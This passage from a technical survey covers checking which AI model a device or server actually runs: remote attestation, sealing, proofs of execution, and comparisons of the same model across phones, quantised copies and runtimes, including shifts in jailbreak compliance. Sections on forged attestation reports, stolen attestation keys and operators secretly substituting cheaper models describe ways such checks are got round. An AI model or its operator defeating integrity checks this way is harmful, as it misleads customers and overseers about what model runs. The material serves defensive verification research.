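The weights are usually in a data file that the scanner opens long after it starts, so the measurements above may cover everything on the device except the model. The program that runs the model can add it by hashing the file and either extending the register with the hash or writing the hash into a free field of the report before the chip signs. In both cases the chip's signature identifies the program, but the program supplies the model's hash and the chip never examines the model. The verifier therefore has to know that the approved program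 hashes the same bytes that it then loads.

On Android, the package hash covers a model that ships inside the app's package. An app that downloads its model later needs an additional step, such as signing the model's hash with the attested private key.

An attestation report should cover the rest of the configuration as well as the weights. Kimi K2 made far fewer valid tool calls on vLLM than on Moonshot's service, but a report that covered only the weights would have been identical for both. For the pill scanners, the configuration includes the list of drug names, the image settings and the runtime.

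Attestation could show cloud customers whether they get the model they pay for, which they usually cannot check from outside. They may not know what hash to expect from a closed model, but they could at least see when the hash changes. The customer's encrypted connection must end inside the attested software, however, or the operator could attest one server and answer from another.

### What a valid report leaves open

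The main limit of remote attestation, according to Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) in *VECODI*, is that it certifies what software a device has installed but guarantees nothing about what the device computes afterwards. If the company had approved a model with a hidden backdoor, every scanner with that model would pass attestation.

The register also doesn't record changes made after loading. If an attacker exploits a bug in the running program to change the weights in memory, the register keeps its start-up value. A fresh challenge doesn't help, because the chip signs that old measurement with the new number, even on a scanner that has run for four months without a restart.

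The camera is another weak point. If somebody holds a printed photograph of a pill in front of the lens, the scanner can describe a pill that isn't there even when all its software is genuine.

*AttestLLM* (2025) tries to check a language model while it runs. The developer hides a watermark in the weights, a pattern that a checker with the right secret can recognise. The model runs in ordinary memory, and at each step a protected enclave examines a changing sample of the model's transformer blocks, its repeated units. Sampling keeps the computation small enough for a phone.

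Suppose a model has 32 blocks, an attacker has replaced one, and each step checks four at random. A single step has a 12.5% chance of catching the replacement, and twenty steps have about a 93% chance, assuming the check recognises a bad block whenever it samples one. Developers usually design watermarks to survive small changes to the weights, so a watermark is better evidence against a wholesale replacement than against a small edit.

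### Reference values for a mixed fleet

A cloud operator with identical servers may need only a handful of reference values. The scanner company has 72 possible configurations, so it has to maintain 72 values if it checks only the final register. With the log, it can check each component separately. Three operating-system versions for four chips make 12 builds, and three models at two precisions for four chips make 24 files, so it needs only 36 hashes. If each chip also has five firmware versions in use, the number of final values rises to 360, while the number of component hashes rises only to 56.

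The company doesn't write most of that software. When the operating system's supplier issues a security patch, the new build has a new hash, and the company needs that hash before the first scanner installs the patch. If the hash arrives late, the verifier will reject patched scanners while still accepting unpatched ones.

The company can reduce this work by accepting any component that a named authority has signed, as long as its security version is high enough. Android's certificates contain the fields a verifier would need to apply this rule. The company would not have to update a hash for each patch, but it would accept whatever the supplier signs, including a build that resizes photographs differently. It could sensibly use this looser rule for firmware and require exact hashes for the model and the program that runs it.

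### Devices without a connection

A scanner with no network cannot receive a challenge, but it can use sealing, a local method in which the chip stores the model's decryption key and releases it only when the registers hold the values the company specified. If somebody changes the operating system, the register values no longer match and the model stays encrypted.

Sealing needs no verifier, so the company cannot later revoke a scanner's access to a model. A model with a known fault will continue to unlock as long as the scanner's software stays the same. A new operating system changes the register values, so the updater has to seal the key to the new values before the restart, or the scanner will be unable to unlock the model. The company could add an expiry date, but this would bring the usual problems with clocks and poorly connected pharmacies.

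The scanner could also save signed records of its work for a technician to collect on the next visit. An auditor could then establish in December which model the scanner used in June. This would help trace any harm, though too late to prevent it.

### Verifiable answers from a very small chip

A chip with no protected place for a key cannot attest convincingly, because anyone who takes over its software can copy the key and sign anything. Many newer microcontrollers have modest protection through Arm's TrustZone-M, which divides the chip into a Secure World for keys and critical code and a Normal World for everything else. The Secure World typically has only tens of kilobytes of working memory, too little for most models.

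Kiri and colleagues designed VECODI for such chips to let a distant party check that a result came from a particular model, and to stop whoever holds the device from copying the model. Earlier designs put some or all of the inference code in the Secure World with the keys, where a bug in that code could expose the keys. VECODI leaves the inference code in the Normal World and protects it there for as long as it needs protection.

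Before the model is used, the Secure World checks the hash of the code and the model, decrypts the secret part of the weights into memory and closes that memory to all other software. When an authorised request arrives, it disables interrupts, opens the memory and lets the inference code run to the end without interruption. It then erases the working data, closes the memory and signs a proof that links the code, the model's identifier, the request's number and settings, and the result.

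Researchers call this a proof of execution. Unlike plain attestation, it provides evidence about a particular computation. Because the protected code also reads the sensor, the proof shows that no other software on the device tampered with the picture on its way to the model, though it would not detect the printed photograph. The verifier doesn't need to see the picture, so a patient's image can stay on the device.

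The request number prevents the reuse of old requests and lets the developer limit how often a customer runs the model. This limit makes it harder to copy the model by training a second model on its answers to a large number of questions.

The team tested the design on a development board with a 110-megahertz processor, 64 kilobytes of secure memory and 192 kilobytes of normal memory. The image classifier took up about 76 kilobytes, and they encrypted only its last three layers, roughly half of the total. One inference took 1,161.76 milliseconds, compared with 1,160.93 for the baseline, a reported overhead of 0.07%.

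That figure understates how much time the method adds, because it leaves out the 230 milliseconds needed to sign the proof. The comparison omits signing because the baseline would also have to sign its answers. On a device that now signs nothing, adding the method would make each answer take about a fifth longer. The intended baseline put the whole model in the Secure World, but it did not fit into 64 kilobytes, so the team used a substitute. The team notes that a shared secret could replace the slow signature, but then whoever checks the proofs could also forge them.

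More importantly, the design requires its users to trust little code. The Secure World needed 1,523 lines, compared with 34,865 for the conventional design. Those lines stay the same when the developer changes the model, so one team can review them once for many products.

The researchers also tried one attack of each type they had planned for: reading the protected weights, overwriting the code, replaying a request, exceeding the usage limit and substituting a different model identity. The device blocked all five. This confirms that the prototype follows its design, but it is weak evidence that the device would withstand an attacker who looks for bugs. The design assumes that the Secure World has no bugs. It also excludes attacks that disturb the chip physically or measure its emissions, which is a large exclusion when the attacker has the device. Interrupts stay off for more than a second,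 so the current version would not suit a controller that has to react to anything else during that time.

### Who is protected from whom

Companies now use the same basic protocol for quite different purposes. Three designs show the range.

| Design | What it protects | From whom | Whom the protected party still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISeal | A phone owner's personal data | Malicious apps and a compromised operating system | Google and the makers of the phone and its chip |
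| Weight Custody Manifest | A developer's weights | The customer who runs the machine | The chip's maker and the operator of the key broker |
| Private Cloud Compute | A user's requests | Apple's staff and intruders in its data centres | Apple as the maker of the chips and the software |

#### AISeal

*Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, October 2026) presents Google's new protected virtual machine for personal data on Android phones. Google designed it to keep the data isolated even if an attacker controls the whole main operating system. In the full design, an assistant could look up its user's appointments and summarise them inside the virtual machine, and only the finished answer would leave.

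The vault will hold the database first, and Ang and Jiang describe running models in it as a future integration. Sada El-Balad's *A Black Box Inside Your Phone* (2026), an Egyptian news report, says that Google has begun to roll out the protected storage without naming the phones that have it, and has set no date for models and agents. Until those are added, AISeal can protect the data an assistant stores about its user, but a phone with a compatible chip doesn't necessarily run its assistant inside the vault.

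Phones already had a TEE, but Android's developers called it "too privileged and fragmented" in *Android Virtualization Framework* (2022), their slides for the Linux Plumbers Conference. Code inside the TEE has more power over the phone than a database needs, and adding code there gives attackers more to target. Google instead built the vault on a hypervisor, a layer below the operating system that decides which memory each part of the system may use. Google says this hypervisor is the first software of its kind for mass-market electronics to reach Level 5 of SESIP, a security certification scheme.

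A certified hypervisor isn't enough to prove what a device runs, because phones and other small devices run models on accelerators, specialised chips that often have their own path to memory. *Speed Kills* (2026) examined seven accelerators, from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip. On six of them, an app without special rights could get the accelerator to perform privileged operations on its behalf, which security researchers call a confused deputy attack. The operating system restricts the app, but the accelerator has no information about those restrictions.

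The New Indian Express reports that the team came from New York University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. The researchers estimate that the flaw affects more than 128 chip designs and over 100 million devices. The vendors acknowledged the findings, and the flaw is listed in the public register of vulnerabilities. The researchers propose checking the accelerator's memory requests on demand, which slowed programs by about 15% in a simulator.

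The study matters for the next stage because Google plans to give the vault direct access to the phone's accelerator. However, it did not test AISeal, and a hypervisor may block requests that an operating system lets through. *FlexServe* (2026), a research design, shows one way to provide this access. The accelerator alternates between two modes. In protected mode, a monitor cuts off the main operating system's access to the accelerator, isolates its driver and limits it to protected memory. The monitor reverses these restrictions when ordinary apps need the accelerator again.

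#### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest is a scheme for releasing a model's decryption key only to approved machines. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE told Help Net Security that it "protects the model from the customer." The customer's processor, and the graphics processor if the developer requires it, must each produce evidence tied to a single-use challenge, a measurement of the running software and a transport key. A broker encrypts the model's key so that only this running copy of the software can decrypt it.

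OPAQUE says that its own hardware runs used an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public version uses synthetic evidence and runs the broker and the protected workload in one ordinary program.

The developer can later tell the broker to stop releasing keys to a machine. This doesn't by itself remove weights the machine has already decrypted, so prompt withdrawal also depends on the approved software shutting down or periodically requesting permission again.

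#### Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Here the phone is the verifier, and it encrypts a request only for servers whose attested software appears in a public log. Apple cannot remove a log entry without leaving a trace. It also publishes the software images, so researchers can examine the software that a logged hash identifies.

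The public log lets outsiders see which software hashes Apple has approved, which attestation alone does not. Apple makes the chips, writes the software and sets the reference values, so a private list of approved hashes would show only that Apple approves of its own servers. With a public list, Apple could still write a version that copies users' requests, but it would have to publish that version's hash where outsiders can find it. This helps users only if someone reads the log.

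Google's Private AI Compute takes a similar approach. According to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026), Google publishes a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit, and devices will be able to verify the software before they send personal data. The service used to erase everything at the end of a task, but Google now plans to keep information about users between tasks, encrypted under keys that only their devices hold.

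The protected server still has to decrypt the memories briefly to use them. An attacker who breaks into a service that stores nothing gets only the requests that pass through during the break-in. If the service stores memories, the attacker could also get whatever the server decrypts from earlier sessions, which makes a forged attestation more valuable.

### Forged reports and stolen keys

All of these designs assume that only a genuine, protected processor can produce a valid signature. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that this assumption can fail on current servers. With physical access and second-hand equipment worth less than 1,000 dollars, the researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel processors that had the highest trust status. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around 170,000 dollars.

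With a stolen key, researchers could sign any attestation report on a machine with no protection. They also ran work on an unprotected graphics processor while passing NVIDIA's attestation, in part by presenting a report from another computer. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted a program's signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out that the attacker must also take over the operating system's kernel. This makes the attack harder for an intruder, but the machine's owner already controls the kernel and can open the case without time pressure.

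Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will prevent physical attacks of this kind. SecurityWeek reports that both companies issued advisories, and SC Media reports that neither intends to release a fix. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel told them an update could not fix the memory encryption in existing processors. The companies' position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but less so for buyers who chose the technology because they don't trust the person who has the machine.

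The Weight Custody Manifest shows why physical access matters. If the customer rents a protected server from a large cloud company, the customer has no physical access, and the developer relies on the cloud company to guard the hardware. If the server is on the customer's own premises, a customer who might try to steal the weights has physical access to it. OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved this problem, and Help Net Security notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key was authorised or stolen. The problem is worse for decentralised inference, because anyone may join with a machine at home, and the network may have no information about them except their attestation.

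Chuang and colleagues report that some networks now try to verify that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only specific processors on an approved list. A list makes sense for a device fleet too. A verifier that accepts any genuine chip of a given type is only as secure as the least protected chip of that type anywhere, since one stolen key can sign for an unlimited number of false machines. The scanner company knows which chips it bought, so it can accept only those and allow no more than one active scanner per key. A thief who extracts a key can then impersonate only one scanner.

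Some flaws can be patched. The New Indian Express reports that ETH Zurich researchers found a weakness in AMD's server processors that would have let a dishonest cloud provider read protected memory and forge attestations, and that AMD has issued patches. Such flaws turn up fairly regularly, and the blog Unmitigated Risk lists attacks on Intel's or AMD's protections in every year from 2023 to 2025.

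A patch helps a remote verifier only if the verifier then rejects processors without it. A data-centre operator can update every server and raise the minimum accepted version soon afterwards. An edge developer who raises the minimum that quickly cuts off every device that has missed the patch. If the scanner company waits for the 10,000 scanners it has not heard from, it must keep accepting reports that an attacker could forge.

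### Attestation against the owner

Unlike most security features, which protect a machine's owner from other people, attestation lets other people check what the owner is running. A hospital that runs a model under the Weight Custody Manifest cannot inspect or adjust the weights on a server it has paid for, and the developer can withhold the key the next time the server starts. An app's developer could likewise block it on a phone because the owner has replaced the operating system, even if the new one is safer.

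Android's design shows how much depends on who decides which devices are acceptable. A protected virtual machine can attest only if a provisioning service such as Google's recognises the phone, and its certificate marks it as secure only if every stage of start-up ran in normal mode. The slides from 2022 listed copy protection and safeguarding machine-learning models among the uses of these virtual machines, along with safeguarding health data and other personal information. The first two uses mainly serve companies that want to restrict what the phone's owner can do, while the others serve the owner.

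In 2003 Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, proposed owner override, which would let owners have their computers sign any report they chose. Outsiders could then no longer penalise people for changing their own software. The dispute has continued. In 2023 Google proposed letting websites request an attestation from a visitor's device, but dropped the plan within months after strong criticism.

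Owner override would protect the hospital, but it has a serious drawback. If owners could choose what their machines report, Apple, which owns the Private Cloud Compute servers, could have one report that it was running the approved software while it ran something else, and the user's phone could not tell. A patient who sends records to a hospital's server likewise has an interest in a report that the hospital cannot alter. Any protocol that protects people from the owner of a remote computer will also work against them when they are the owner.

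Developers also argue that without such protection they would not let valuable weights leave their data centres at all. The hospital can choose an open-weight model instead if a comparable one exists, but this option is little help when only one company sells a model that reads a certain kind of scan.

Much of the conflict is about terms that the buyer and the developer can negotiate. They can limit the report to the virtual machine that holds the model, so the hospital can still change everything else on the server. The contract can require six months' notice before the broker withdraws a key. The hospital can also run its own verifier with its own reference values, and refuse to send patient data to a new version of the model until its staff have tested it.

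## Laboratory comparisons: the same model on different devices

Attestation can show the scanner company which model and software each scanner has loaded, but not whether a test on one scanner predicts how another will behave. Somebody has to run the same model on both scanners and compare the outputs to find that out.

### Five phones and one classifier

In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a room with light-blocking curtains. The five included a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR and cheaper phones from LG, HTC and Motorola. The researchers used each phone to photograph the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks from five angles, for a total of 68,125 photos. They ran the photos through one copy of MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, kept its weights fixed,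 and checked its classifications by hand.

The model's accuracy was between 59 and 64% on every phone, but for 14 to 17% of the images, it was right on at least one phone and wrong on at least one other. The researchers called this percentage "instability". An image that every phone gets wrong doesn't count towards it, even if the wrong answers differ. A company that tested each phone separately would have seen only the similar accuracy figures and thought the phones much alike.

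Instability cannot be calculated from accuracy figures alone. Suppose two devices each classify 60 pictures out of 100 correctly. If they are right on the same 60, instability is zero. If the first is right on pictures 1 to 60 and the second on pictures 41 to 100, both are right on only 20 pictures and exactly one is right on the other 80, so instability is 80%. In general, if both devices have accuracy $a$, instability can be anywhere from 0 to $2\min(a, 1-a)$. At 95% accuracy, the upper limit is 10%.

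A model can give different labels to near-identical photos from the same phone. The Galaxy took two photos of a water bottle about a second apart, without anyone touching it, and the model labelled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle". Labels differed much less often between repeated photos from one phone than between photos from different phones, so differences between the phones did contribute to the instability. Instability also tends to rise with the number of devices compared, because each extra device adds another chance of a different label. A fleet with 24 configurations could therefore have a higher instability figure than these five phones even if no single configuration were worse.

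### Cameras mattered more than processors

Cidon and colleagues then varied one part of the process at a time.

| What varied | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression quality (three levels) | 54.0 to 54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 53.9 to 55.2% | 9.66% |
| Image-processing software (two programs) | 50.0 and 54.8% | 14.11% |
| Processor and operating system (five other phones) | not reported | 0.64% |

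The compression tests used raw photos from the Samsung and the iPhone, all compressed with the same software. The lowest JPEG quality shrank the average file from 3.05 to 0.25 megabytes and slightly raised accuracy, but the model classified 7.6% of the images correctly at one quality and incorrectly at another.

Image processing had the largest effect. A phone's image signal processor turns the sensor's readings into a picture by correcting colour and removing noise, among other steps. The researchers could not fully access this processor on any phone, so they used two desktop programs instead, ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop. The 14.11% instability they measured is therefore only a rough guide to how much two real phones differ. Accuracy was also almost five points lower with Photoshop, so some of the instability arose because one program suited the model less well.

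To test the effect of processors and operating systems, the researchers gave five other phones identical image files instead of using the cameras. Three phones produced matching results. The Huawei and Xiaomi results matched each other but differed slightly from the rest, and hashes of the decoded images showed that these two phones decoded JPEG files differently. The difference disappeared with PNG files. The researchers found no significant effect from the processor or operating system, at least for this small classifier.

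### Training a model to tolerate different phones

A developer cannot photograph everything with every phone on the market, so Cidon and colleagues tried to make the model less sensitive to the differences. In stability training, the model sees each training picture $x$ together with an altered version $x'$, and pays a penalty if it treats them differently:

$$L(x, x') = L_0(x) + \alpha L_s(x, x').$$

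Here $L_0$ is the ordinary classification loss, $L_s$ measures how much the model's results differ between the two versions, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Instability between the two phones was lowest, at 3.91%, when $x$ was a Samsung photo and $x'$ was the matching iPhone photo, compared with 7.22% after ordinary fine-tuning on Samsung photos. Using ten iPhone photos per type of object gave 4.22%. Using artificial changes to colour, brightness and compression instead of new photos gave 4.52%, compared with 6.62% for that method's own baseline.

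The researchers report a reduction of up to about 75%, but the fall from 7.22% to 3.91% is a 46% reduction. They don't state the starting point for the larger figure. A fall from about 15.6% to 3.91% would produce it, so they probably started from the model before any fine-tuning. If so, the 75% includes the benefit of ordinary fine-tuning.

Only two of the five phones could supply raw photos. Processing those photos in the same way for both phones cut instability by 11.5% on average. Counting an answer as correct if it was among the model's top three reduced instability by about 30%. A pill scanner using this approach would have to show the pharmacist three drugs to choose from.

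### Equal scores after quantisation

Recent experiments have found the same pattern when developers quantise language models. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested two Cloudflare models, Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) and Clef (27 billion), which choose from fixed options, such as which of 77 requests a bank customer is making. On 31,275 public questions, Clef scored 83.7% both at 16 bits and in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format for the runtime llama.cpp. The 4-bit copy gave six fewer correct answers.

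Behind that difference of six, 436 answers had gone from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right. (Another 134 had changed from one wrong answer to another.) If $b$ answers out of $N$ get worse and $c$ get better, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{c-b}{N}, \qquad \text{instability} = \frac{b+c}{N}.$$

Opposite changes cancel in the first formula, as *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) also points out, and add up in the second. Here instability is 2.8%.

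Most of the changes were on questions where the original model was unsure. It gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 17.7% of the questions, and these accounted for 89% of the changed answers. This suggests a compromise in which the small copy answers most questions and sends the uncertain ones to the full-precision model. When Blagojevich and Sunderland tried this with the 9-billion-parameter model, sending 17 to 18% of public questions gave 99.5 to 99.7% agreement with the original. On their own business data, they had to send 26 to 30%.

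Other experiments found little change. In *Before the Flip* (2026), 4-bit quantisation changed 265 of 9,000 yes-or-no answers (2.9%) from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points across five models, although the paper argues that the types of failure shift. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) found that multiple-choice answers depended more on the order of the options after quantisation, but the increase was no larger than lost accuracy alone would produce.

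On a device with limited memory, quantising a larger model can also be a better choice than using a smaller one. Clef at 4 bits takes up 16.6 gigabytes, slightly less than the smaller model at 16 bits, and it was about 1.45 points more accurate.

### Refusals can move in either direction

Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but quantisation may change this behaviour while preserving general quality. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 pairings of model and format across six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine pairings, a standard quality score improved or fell by less than 2 points while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points.

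Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that use sample text to choose the rounded weights. The worst case was a 4-bit GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points. Compression rarely improves a model that much, so the score, which measures similarity to reference answers, probably reflected something other than quality. This is another reason not to use it as a substitute for a safety test.

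In the llama.cpp formats between 8 and 4 bits, by contrast, the judged refusal rate changed by less than 3 points. AI models did all the judging. A second model relabelled 11,470 items and confirmed all nine cases, but no human checked the labels.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found changes in both directions. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) at 16 bits, and its default 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it was not better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

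Qwen2.5 3B became less safe in a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. An AI judge rated 18.0% of the continuations harmful at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits. By Kaya's own labels, the increase was 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. A third model, Qwen3 4B, showed no significant change in either test.

To test whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect, Kaya used the rounding error that quantisation adds to each weight to make several altered 16-bit copies of each model. Copies with the errors shuffled, or with random noise of equal size, had an average effect on refusals close to zero. Reversing the sign of every error appeared to move refusals the opposite way, though the change was not significant on its own. Doubling the real errors increased the effect, and halving them reduced it.

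This is fairly good evidence that the change depends on the particular rounding errors in a copy, although six random versions per model give only a rough estimate. With half the real error, Llama was already 5.8 points less compliant, while a common measure of general quality had hardly changed. A developer who relied on that measure would probably have missed the drop.

It may also explain why two careful studies can disagree. Kadadekar found that a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused harmful requests about 21 points less often than the original. Kaya found that a GPTQ copy of the same model complied with jailbreaks 5.2 points less often than the original. The studies used different prompts and different copies, although both copies were made with 4-bit GPTQ. The description "Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit GPTQ" is therefore not precise enough to assume that a safety result for one copy applies to another.

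The 8-bit copies in Kaya's study showed no significant change in refusal rates, although the label changed on 3 to 10% of individual prompts. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), quantisation mostly left accuracy steady or lowered it. It also made models either more or less consistent in the language they reasoned in, depending on the model, the language and the method.

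### Runtimes and chips

A model can also behave differently when its weights keep their full precision and only the runtime changes. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on six runtimes, using the same chip type, prompts and decoding settings. On school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 78.5% on the reference runtime and 61.9% on Ollama. Its vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 points between runtimes.

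Those results are the extremes. On the same mathematics problems, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's scores differed by only 0.09 points across all six runtimes. Excluding Ollama reduces the DeepSeek gap to 4.9 points. In a science test, the DeepSeek model's answers were also more than 9,000 tokens shorter on average under Ollama, so rounding differences are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Pape and colleagues attribute the differences partly to runtime defaults that users can correct.

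Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, found a similar mixture with three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. On vLLM, Llama and Gemma scored almost the same as on the reference runtime, while Qwen's scores moved by 2.5 points on average. Llama's scores moved by 4.9 points on LangChain, even though LangChain passes prompts to the same weights and engine as the reference. Prompt handling caused that difference, as it did most of the Kimi K2 failures on vLLM.

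Blagojevich and Sunderland measured several of these influences on the same 2,400 questions, so their sizes can be compared directly.

| What changed | Changed answers, 9B model | Changed answers, 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp restarted, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| vLLM restarted, 16-bit / 8-bit / 4-bit | 0 / 5 / 20 | 4 / 0 / 22 |
| Reference runtime replaced by llama.cpp / vLLM | 6 / 8 | 16 / 13 |
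| Requests processed eight at a time instead of singly | 8 | 15 |
| Different low-level code for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| 16 to 8 bits, on llama.cpp / vLLM | 21 / 51 | 25 / 39 |
| 16 to 4 bits, on llama.cpp / vLLM | 139 / 139 | 84 / 136 |

Using a 4-bit copy of the model changed far more answers than any other factor. The 8-bit llama.cpp copies changed barely more answers than restarting the 4-bit copy on vLLM did, so someone comparing two single runs could mistake one effect for the other. All these results come from one type of NVIDIA machine.

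There is less evidence about chips. Pape and colleagues repeated their comparison on a second NVIDIA processor and found gaps between runtimes of up to 17.2 points, about as large as on the first. This suggests that the runtimes cause the gaps, but does not show how many answers change when only the chip changes. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite two other measurements. Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported that accuracy varied by up to 9% depending on the type and number of graphics processors and the number of requests handled together. The company TurinTech, however, compared quantised copies of Clef with the original on three types of graphics processor, and agreement at 8 bits was 98.8 to 99.0% on all three.

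### Why identical requests can get different answers

Computers store most of the numbers in a model with a limited number of digits, so the order in which a chip adds them can affect the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100 and four copies of 0.4. If it starts with 100, the first addition gives 100.4, which rounds back to 100, and the other three additions do the same. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.6, then 101.6, which rounds to 102. If this sum is one token's score and another token has a score of 101, the order of addition determines which token the model produces, and every later token depends on that choice.

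A language model usually picks tokens partly at random. With greedy decoding, it always picks the token with the highest score, so identical requests should get identical answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

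The main cause of the variation in answers was the other traffic on the server. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the batch's size, so a user's answer can change because other people are using the service. Engineers often blame the parts of a graphics processor that work at once and finish in an unpredictable order, but when researchers repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor, the results were identical to the last bit.

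Batch-invariant computation adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical. It was slower in a separate test with a smaller model, where 1,000 shorter answers took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the researchers had not fully optimised the code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the method was added to the SGLang runtime.

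As Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, point out, results are identical only if the model, the software and the device all stay the same. Batch-invariant computation can make a cloud service repeatable, but it cannot make a phone agree with a server, or a 4-bit copy with its original. (Auditors can use that last kind of difference to detect quantisation from a model's outputs.)

A model's results may be easier to reproduce on a private device than in the cloud, because the device often handles one request at a time. Blagojevich and Sunderland ran llama.cpp this way and got identical results after every restart. But they cite work by Patodiya (2026) in which repeated llama.cpp runs diverged when the runtime reused stored calculations from earlier prompts.

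### Which configurations need their own test

The scanner company's 24 configurations use only eight model files, and the company should compare each file with the full-precision original on the same labelled photographs. Testing the precision and the runtime separately isn't enough, because their combined effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. On the smaller Clef model, switching to vLLM changed 8 answers and then switching to 8-bit precision changed 51, but making both changes at once changed 47.

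After testing each file under one operating-system version, the company has 16 configurations left. It can start with a quicker check by running a few thousand stored photographs under the new version and comparing the answers with those it already has. If none of the answers change for 2,400 randomly chosen photographs, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of changed answers is below about 0.15%. If some answers change, a person needs to review only those photographs, because unchanged answers cannot cause a difference in accuracy.

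If 67 photographs switch between right and wrong with no overall direction, the number switching each way should usually be within about eight of 33. Kaya's Llama prompts split 54 to 13, which would almost never happen by chance. The company should also restart the system and repeat the run several times to find out how many answers change between runs on the same system. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started one 4-bit copy three times, two of the runs differed on only 4 answers, but each differed from the remaining run on 22.

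Tests on stored photographs don't measure the effect of the camera, which mattered most in the phone experiment. A new camera therefore needs a test with newly photographed pills, as does an operating-system update that changes how the camera processes pictures. Every quantised copy of a chat model needs separate tests for refusals, repeated when the runtime or prompt template changes.

None of these experiments shows how often a fault will occur in a real pharmacy. Cidon and colleagues photographed a screen in a darkened room, which left out scratched lenses, poor light and hurried users. The language-model studies mostly used greedy decoding, while many chat products choose tokens at random. The inputs also matter, since quantisation changed more answers on Blagojevich and Sunderland's business data than on their public questions. They believe this was mainly because the model was less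 certain on the business data, which they have not published, so nobody else can check the result. If they are right, a pharmacy with many worn or unusual pills will get more changed answers than the company's test set predicts, even on a scanner whose configuration passed every test.

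## Recomputation tests: checking a model run by an unknown operator

In decentralised inference, where strangers run models for pay, an operator can save money by substituting a compressed copy or a smaller model for the one the customer ordered. *IMMACULATE* (2026) also considers operators who bill for more tokens than they delivered. Customers will rarely notice either practice from a single answer. However, a 4-bit copy of a model answers a few per cent of questions differently from the original. Although these differences inconvenience honest developers, a suspicious customer can look for them as evidence of substitution.

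If the model is open-weight, the customer can repeat a sample of the operator's computations by running an unmodified copy on a trusted machine, called the verifier.

### Exact comparison

The verifier cannot require identical answers, because machines that run the claimed model but round differently sometimes produce a different word, and the text after that word then differs too.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that exact comparison can still work if the operator records the right conditions. In tests on two common runtimes, repeated runs gave bit-identical results when the graphics processor type, software versions, number format, division of work between processors and batch size stayed the same. This also held across different cards of the same type. The only true randomness came from certain code for integer-quantised models.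 Of these conditions, only the batch size changes while a server is running, so the operator would have to record one extra number per step.

The verifier may not need the same hardware as the operator. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the results of several NVIDIA chips bit for bit, although most tests covered single blocks of a 4-billion-parameter model.

This approach would suit a network where the exact software each member runs is known. An open network that accepts many chips and runtimes would have to model each of them. Karvonen and colleagues expect such networks will still need statistical tests, which tolerate small differences between honest operators' results.

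### How Token-DiFR works

Karvonen and colleagues call their main test Token-DiFR, for "divergence from reference". It relies on how language models pick tokens at random. At each step the model gives every possible token a score. Most modern runtimes then add random noise to each score and take the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a generator that produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. If the customer and the operator agree on a seed, an honest operator's output is almost completely determined. In the experiments, more than 98% of the operator's tokens exactly matched the verifier's.

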